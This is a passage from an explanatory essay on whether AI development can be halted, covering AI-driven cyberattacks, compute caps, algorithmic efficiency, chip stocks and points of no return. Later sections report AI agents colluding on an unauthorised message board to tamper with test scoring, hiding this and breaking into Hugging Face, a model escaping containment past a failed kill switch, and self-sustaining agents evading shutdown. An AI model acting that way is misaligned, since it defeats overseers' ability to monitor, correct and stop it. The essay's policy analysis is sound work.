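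The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. But AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost very little to run in large numbers. Within minutes, an agent can find a password that someone forgot to delete and that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

AI can do a lot of harm without inventing anything. Many organisations have survived with poor security because skilled attackers had limited time and concentrated on richer targets. If searching for weaknesses takes almost no effort, attackers can try everyone. A halt in December 2026 would not end this, because attackers already have the software and the open-weight models.

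The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect. It warned that future tools might be quieter. Attackers could build such tools around the same models, so halting training would not guarantee that attacks stayed easy to detect.

### Would defenders catch up?

Defenders have the same models and are using them to find flaws before attackers do. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks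 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defence is not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little if an AI agent fails a thousand times, but a hospital that lets an agent defend its network has to worry that the agent will shut down something important by mistake.

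Fixing flaws also takes work after someone has found them. The Record reported in May that the NCSC was telling organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered problems that had been hidden for years. Attackers can learn from each update roughly where the flaw was, so organisations that install it late can be in more danger than before.

A halt could give defenders time to catch up. A given model can probably find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, and once developers had fixed those, the same model would be less useful to an attacker. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, in which safeguards keep improving while technology stands still. Some danger would remain, because people would keep writing new software with new flaws and some organisations would never update their old systems. But it would be easier to defend against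 a model that had stopped improving than against a series of stronger ones.

### Why would fixed models keep getting more useful?

If training of stronger models stopped, people would still become able to do more with existing ones, partly because of better tools. A model that can run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake can finish tasks that it could not complete by answering a single question. In the autumn's attacks, for example, attackers got much more out of cheap models by putting them inside software that organised the models' work.

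People can also train an existing model further for one task, such as reading medical scans or finding flaws in one kind of software. This could make it much better at that task without making it stronger overall, and a government would need to decide whether to allow it during the halt. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could do it privately whatever the government decided. Companies could also run more copies of the same models as they built more data centres, and falling training costs could let more developers build models as good as existing ones.

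Wider adoption of existing systems may matter most. Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that there was already a "massive product overhang", meaning that society had learned to use only a small part of what existing models could do. Irving thinks people would keep finding better uses for them even if training stopped for ten years. He bases this mostly on his own experience and on how well models write software. Reed pointed out that the gains were not yet visible in statistics on economic growth. New technologies often take years to affect those statistics, so Irving could still be right, but nobody has measured the overhang.

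Irving uses this point to argue that a halt would be less damaging than people fear, because the economy could keep growing with existing models. He admits that stronger models would do more, and more cheaply, but he would rather have time to make them safe. The same argument applies to harm. If businesses would need ten years to discover everything today's models can do, criminals and armies might need as long, and the danger from an unchanged model could keep rising for much of that time.

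Employers would also keep finding work that existing models can do, so people could go on losing jobs for years after the last training run. But they could choose new careers with more confidence if AI's abilities had stopped changing. A halt would leave control of the strongest hosted models with the few companies that own them and the governments that can give those companies orders. Irving thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow frontier development if they agreed to. A government could use existing models to read and sort millions of private messages, a job that once took a large secret police force. Open-weight models spread some of this power more widely, but criminals and dictators can download them too.

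### Discoveries that outlast the models

Deleting a model does not erase what people have learned from it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government first. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect newer American standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

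Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The danger therefore seems limited so far, but outsiders cannot judge it well without knowing which algorithms are weak.

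If both companies destroyed the models tomorrow, the weaknesses would still exist and some of the companies' employees would still know about them. The two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same, especially now that others know the weaknesses exist. The remedy is to replace the cryptography, and both companies now plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Even that may not protect old messages, because if the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, an attacker who has already recorded some could read them later.

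A slowdown would still help here. Attackers may not yet have models good enough to rediscover the weaknesses, and the longer that lasts, the more banks, hospitals and governments can switch to safer systems.

### Could today's models cause an existential catastrophe?

No evidence shows that the models available to the public in December 2026 would cause an existential catastrophe by themselves. An attack on hospitals, water supplies or power stations could kill people, perhaps many. But killing everyone, or permanently ruining humanity's future, is far beyond anything attackers have done with AI or that AISI's test measured. AI agents can also do damage that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, but that incident did not come close to a global disaster.

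Existing models are more likely to contribute to enormous loss of life through disease. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biology, the median expert thought that AI as good as a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems would raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts expected that safeguards on hosted models and compulsory screening of DNA orders could together lower it to about 0.4%. Open-weight models would weaken the protection from hosted-model safeguards, which makes screening more important. The chance of an epidemic that ended humanity would be much lower.

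The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because the strongest models are new. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November. Even if it created a 20% yearly risk of catastrophe, which almost nobody believes, the chance of getting through the first month without one would be 98%.

In Gan's illustrative figures, the year-long pause at the start of the takeoff adds 0.028 to H, while the whole takeoff adds about 1.4, so nearly all the danger comes from building stronger systems. But 0.028 a year is 28 times the background hazard of 0.1% in earlier examples. If the hazard stayed that high, H would reach 1 after about 36 years. For a few years, a halt at that level would therefore be much safer than the takeoff, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement unless people used the time to make the existing models less dangerous.

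## Could AI keep improving if chips and training runs were capped?

To keep AI from getting stronger, a government needs something it can count. Most proposals count compute, either the chips a developer owns or the number of arithmetic operations it uses to train a model. Chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so inspectors can track them much more easily than ideas. But researchers keep finding methods that produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a limit on compute does not directly stop that progress.

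### Two ways to build a stronger model

Suppose C is the number of operations a developer spends on training and A is the efficiency of its methods, with today's methods set at 1. Then

effective compute = C × A

and models with the same effective compute are about equally capable. A developer who spends 10^25 operations using methods ten times better than today's gets roughly what 10^26 operations would buy now. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that gains from hardware and from methods multiply in this way.

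A can still grow if C is capped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes restricting some AI research as well as the size of training runs.

Capping compute alone would still slow AI progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about twelvefold. Ability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so freezing compute while methods kept improving at that rate would leave progress at about 44% of its earlier pace. If methods improve sixfold a year, the figure is 56%. *My picture of the present in AI*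 guesses that better methods account for 60 to 80% of progress, in which case a cap would slow progress even less.

### How fast do methods improve?

Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to train a program to recognise pictures as well as AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Language models seem to have improved faster. The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold every year.

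Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, placing the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty on a single scale. This let them compare the compute used by older and newer models of equal ability, even if the models never took the same test. The method treats ability as one number, although a model can be excellent at programming and mediocre at reading maps.

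*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) points out that the choice of target matters too. Better methods look unimportant if the target is easy, because old methods soon reach it with a bit more compute, but they seem to explain nearly all of the gain if it is hard. Tom Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026).

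If methods improve by a factor g each year, the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor R after ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years. For an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, this gives:

| Yearly gain | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

### What happens to a fixed limit?

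The Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second at half its top speed. A developer would need 25,000 of them for about three months to perform 10^26 operations. After 4.2 years of threefold gains each year, 250 would be enough for the same result. At 2025 prices, the first set of chips would cost nearly $800 million and the second about $8 million.

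The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent outside inspected sites. Sixteen H100s need about four years to perform 10^24 operations but only two weeks to perform 10^22. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 after 4.2 years, and a small hidden group could then train it in two weeks. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

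In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if nothing limited the speed of its research.

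California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier models that need extra safety measures. Each year, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models lawmakers were worried about, unless developers' spending grows fast enough to compensate. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

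Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. That would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate, after which legislators would have to lower it again. The investor David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point, since 2,500 H100s can perform that many operations in three months and a well-funded start-up can afford them. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. Exempting small companies would reduce the number of harmless models covered, but a small company could then build a dangerous model without being covered.

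Some readers saw Kaplan's figures as a serious problem for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that one plan for a slowdown would publish new algorithms, assuming that inspectors could watch every group of chips big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, hidden groups of chips become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" Claude models, and that the strongest probably used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that with this year's better methods an equally strong model would take about 10^26. If so, a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would still keep such a model out of reach for several years.

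### Could a limit follow ability instead?

Legislators could avoid the erosion by limiting what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. If the model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because somebody might steal it or it might act on its own, the test comes too late. A compute limit has the great advantage of applying before training starts.

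Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested an intermediate approach that bases common limits partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. A developer with better methods would reach such a limit with less compute, so the limit would not erode the way a compute cap would.

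Kaplan's main objection to capping loss is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137, so a cap on loss would have blocked it before the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse without losing much revenue, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of how much AI speeds up AI research. This is sensible, but a government would then have to enforce limits on several disputed measures instead of one.

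### Would the gains continue under a cap?

The table assumes that methods would improve as quickly under a cap as without one, but work by Gundlach and colleagues gives good reason to doubt this. An earlier estimate was that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other published work added less than another factor of ten.

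Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The largest single advance was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that this change, together with a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, explains 88% of the gains they can reconstruct, measured in logarithms. Progress that appeared to come with time may have come largely from growing compute budgets, which increased the gains from the same ideas.

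If future advances also need scale, a cap would make them less useful. But the small models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and a limit of 10^24 operations would permit models thousands of times larger. Such a limit would still have allowed most of the transformer's benefit. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that nobody will soon train a superintelligence on a laptop than that a treaty limit would hold for decades.

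Davidson thinks the effect is small over short periods and gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, which suggests that the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. At the old scale, however, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. At that lower rate, the computation needed for a given capability would take five years, instead of 3.8, to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^24, which is a useful delay but doesn't solve the problem.

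Researchers also need compute to find better methods, because they test ideas on smaller models and most of the ideas fail. Past gains came while compute for these experiments was growing quickly, so nobody has observed how fast methods improve when it stays fixed. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.7-fold, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take more than twice as long. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single training runs have become a poor guide to ability. A rule that limits only the largest run therefore leaves a company free to use all its other chips for experiments, and limiting its total compute would slow it much more.

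Several people have proposed limiting research compute directly. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and auditors check its records of what each chip was doing. Dean and Larsen think that with extra safeguards the auditors could keep their error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. But a limit on the share also becomes less effective as the company's total compute grows. If that total quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, then after about ten months 20% of it will be more compute than 66% was before the cut.

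What counts as capability research is also open to dispute. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses work that advances capabilities, because companies would have a strong reason to relabel what they do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has offered to publish how it divides its compute, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

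A government could go further and forbid the research itself. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The ban would be worthwhile even if some discoveries still happened. If it cut yearly progress from threefold to 1.2-fold, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take 25 years.

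I expect such a ban to work less well once AI systems do much of the research, because a government can interview scientists but can't easily count the AI agents running in a private data centre. Progress may also speed up. AP (2026) reported in November on an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Average rates can mislead too, because discoveries arrive unevenly and a single one could suddenly erase an agreement's comfortable margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

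### The chips that already exist

The world already has an enormous number of AI chips, so any limit would start from that stock. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, and it has grown a great deal since. Performing 10^26 operations in three months takes 25,000 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the 2025 total. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Old chips will become a smaller share of the world's computing power as companies add more, but that won't make a hidden group of them any less dangerous.

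Most of the chips belong to a few large American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These companies keep them in huge data centres that inspectors could find from their electricity use alone. In a 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's chips and would miss any that were hidden.

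Chips wear out slowly. Companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, mainly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If production halted, there would be no newer chips to switch to, and people would keep using the old ones until they broke. In 2024 Meta reported roughly 200 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory while it trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, about 8% would fail in a year and half would still work after eight years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year over that time, each surviving chip would be about 6,600 times as productive. Waiting for chips to wear out would therefore only work if research had nearly stopped too.

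New production is much easier to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies supply almost all of the fast memory the chips need. China makes its own AI chips with older equipment, but in far smaller numbers. A few governments could therefore halt most of the world's production if they agreed to, without having to find hidden data centres.

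### What happens when a pause ends?

If chip production continued during a pause, it would build up a compute overhang. If a pause on larger training runs lasted two years and the available compute quadrupled each year, the first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as the last one before the pause. Developers might jump straight to that size, skipping several intermediate models that they would probably have released without the pause. People would then lose the chance to notice problems in each of those models.

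An overhang also shortens the delay from a pause. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a fourfold increase in compute over a 12-month pause doubles the speed. If the pause came at the very start of the takeoff, Gan's equations imply that the takeoff would then take about 11 months instead of 18. The year-long pause would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

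A government could prevent this by limiting how quickly developers may use the extra compute. After a year of safety research, the developer in Gan's example could repeat its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, leaving the rest for safety. The extra chips would help if someone could make the developer keep to the slower path after the pause, when its competitors would also be free to advance.

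The other reply is that a halt can also stop chip production. If the stock of chips stayed constant during Gan's 12-month pause and then grew as before, the takeoff would finish a full 12 months late. TSMC also makes processors for phones, so governments would presumably forbid particular chip designs and restrict the specialised memory rather than close whole factories. This would cost chip companies a lot of money, and people would lose some of the benefits of running existing AI models on more chips.

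An overhang of ideas can build up even if chip production stops. If researchers kept finding better methods at the threefold annual rate, the first training run after a two-year pause could be nine times as effective on the same chips. The draft treaty is meant to prevent both kinds of overhang by restricting research and tracking chips, but it lets existing chips keep running AI models already in use. A country that abandoned the treaty could start using those chips for training almost immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

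## Has AI development already passed a point of no return?

Limits on chips, training or research help only while somebody can still impose them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now makes forecasts at the AI Futures Project, argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people could lose that ability years before any disaster. He thinks the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the danger lose most of their influence over it, which might happen before AI controls anything.

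In one of his examples, a company has built an AI agent far more capable than people and is keeping it contained. Nobody knows how to align it, and competitors will release their own versions before anyone can convince them of the danger. Those versions might take years to conquer the world, but people would already have lost their chance to prevent it.

When AI development passes the point of no return depends on how long governments would take to stop it. Suppose people will lose control of AI in 24 months unless governments halt its development, and that negotiating and enforcing a halt takes 18 months. The point of no return is then six months away. If a halt takes 30 months, the point passed six months ago, without any visible sign. A frightening accident might make governments act faster, while faster AI progress would leave them less time. Governments can also postpone the point by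 preparing, for instance by finding out now who owns the world's chips.

Kokotajlo adds that influence may fade over several years, and may already be fading. No single date would then mark the point of no return, and slowing down would become a little less useful each year.

### Four ways to lose control

AI could start improving itself faster than people can follow. Evidence of this would be that researchers could no longer work out, in time to intervene, what their AI systems were changing, or that they tried to halt the work and failed. Fast progress alone would not show that it had happened, because a company can stop a fast project.

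AI agents could also sustain themselves outside anyone's control by earning money and renting computers. If a group of agents kept running and spreading for months while companies and police tried to shut it down, that would be evidence of a point of no return. A single escaped copy would be much weaker evidence, since someone might find and delete it.

Economic or military dependence on AI could become too disruptive to undo. This would be clear if a government wanted to withdraw a dangerous system but gave up because its hospitals, banks or armed forces could not work without it.

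Finally, the people who benefit from AI could become too powerful to restrain. Kokotajlo imagines AI companies making so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes overwhelming, or AI propaganda making politics so tribal that no government takes the danger seriously. Evidence that this had happened would be large majorities repeatedly voting for limits without getting any, or companies openly ignoring limits that legislators had passed. One hostile president or one defeated bill would not show it, because the next election might change both.

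### Is AI already improving itself?

In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He said recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei can see evidence that outsiders can't, but he also runs one of the companies he was describing.

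Some of the best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued for another year, models could do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

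Models are much weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models to do better. Choosing which research to pursue is different because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was right.

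METR also spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

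Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A government that watches only public models will therefore learn late how much time it has before a point of no return.

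A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research work, as METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Compute has not started growing faster, so the whole gain has to come from methods improving faster. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods normally improve sixfold a year, methods would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts this figure at two to three times.

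If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, and only the labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI may now be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Staff at the company informally put it at about twelve. These figures are rough, and Cotra's would be much lower if the true acceleration were 1.3.

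By contrast, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress by October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

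Seven weeks after that model's release, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not claim the process runs without people and stressed that people would keep overseeing it.

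The interview and the October report can both be true. If discoveries are getting harder, a lab may need a lot of help from AI to maintain its old pace, so AI can be a major cause of progress without making it faster. Google released four models in five weeks that autumn, but frequent releases do not show that each model is a bigger improvement. The October report is better evidence about speed, because Google was comparing its progress with an earlier trend. Google may have accelerated afterwards, or Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research.

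### Would the process speed up by itself?

AI that improves AI will not necessarily cause an explosion. If each improvement allows another one 80% as large, the improvements shrink toward zero and their total approaches five times the first one. If each allows another one 120% as large, they keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers whether using AI to improve AI will lead to an explosion in progress. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure about the second, because researchers could still run short of compute for their experiments. He writes that it "still could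 go either way". Even without an explosion, he writes, fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster, which he thinks society could not handle.

The AI Futures Project is more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His forecasts have also moved later at times. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes how he pushed back the dates in *AI 2027*, the group's well-known scenario of AI taking over.

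These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they cannot show that it is already too late for one. In fact, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had been using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The most common reason they gave was to find out how the test was scored so they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

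Some agents ended their own runs early just to gather information for the others. The investigators also found many attempts to hide the cheating, though the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation covered one week and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise the company's systems after that week.

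Amodei points out that the attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. He worries about a more capable swarm with similar aims. In September he warned that, within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period runs from about March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

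The attack showed that a large group of agents can cooperate for days on something nobody asked them to do, but not that they could keep running without OpenAI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explains in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that the agents ran on the company's computers the whole time. They did not copy their weights elsewhere or look for other computers to run on, so as a last resort somebody could have shut the agents down.

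### Could agents support themselves?

Ball thinks agents that nobody can unplug are inevitable. They would pay for their own computing with online work or crime, and spread copies of themselves across many cloud companies. Ball claims to have met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, the agents would have to earn more than they spend, copy themselves onto new machines, and change their methods when conditions changed. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that some agents on decentralised computer networks are already starting to gain this kind of independence, because no single owner of the network can override them. But such a network can hold an agent's money more easily than it can run a powerful model,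 which needs expensive chips that somebody owns.

The cost of those chips gives people a way to fight back. Suppose that running one copy costs $1,000 a month and the copy earns $1,200. If it spends the profit on new copies, the population grows by 20% a month and doubles in about four months. But if cloud companies and police delete 30% of the copies every month, the population shrinks by 16% a month instead. A point of no return would require agents to keep spreading faster than people could remove them, even after people had tried hard to improve their defences.

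Ball does not know how profitable such agents would be. He suggests giving every agent a traceable identity so that banks and cloud companies could refuse to deal with those that commit crimes. That would reduce the danger from agents he considers inevitable. If people can still do a lot to limit these agents' crimes, their arrival would not be a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense.

### Can people still stop?

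OpenAI has stopped work on its strongest models twice since the Hugging Face attack. It first paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The second pause, announced in late September, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and ended on 1 October. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

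The second pause is evidence on both sides. It followed an incident on 20 September in which a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. A kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). People could still stop the company's training, but one of their emergency tools did not work when they needed it.

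OpenAI has since improved its controls. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it wrote that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Noticing a problem can take longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), rules OpenAI announced in August say that automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes.

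An hour might have been fast enough in July, when the agents took a few hours to develop their general method of cheating. But the monitors first have to recognise that something is wrong, and they rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing.

These pauses were also short, and OpenAI chose them itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In February, Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's argument was partly about what happens if one developer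 pauses while others do not.

Governments have a stronger tool in export controls. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Blockchain Commons, which promotes user-controlled computing, took this as proof that a government can switch off a frontier model for everyone overnight. Customers managed without the models for more than two weeks, but this was a mild test of their dependence on AI because they could use other companies' models in the meantime.

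### Has AI crossed any of these lines?

The best argument that people have passed the point of no return is that there may not be enough time left to slow down. This could be true even if nobody has lost control of any AI system. If AI is already doubling the speed of research at a leading company, and the effect compounds, superintelligence could arrive within about a year, though Cotra calls this extrapolation "naive". An international agreement with reliable inspections could easily take longer. The American government does not currently want one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the United States cannot pause because China won't. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science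 at Anthropic, says there that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

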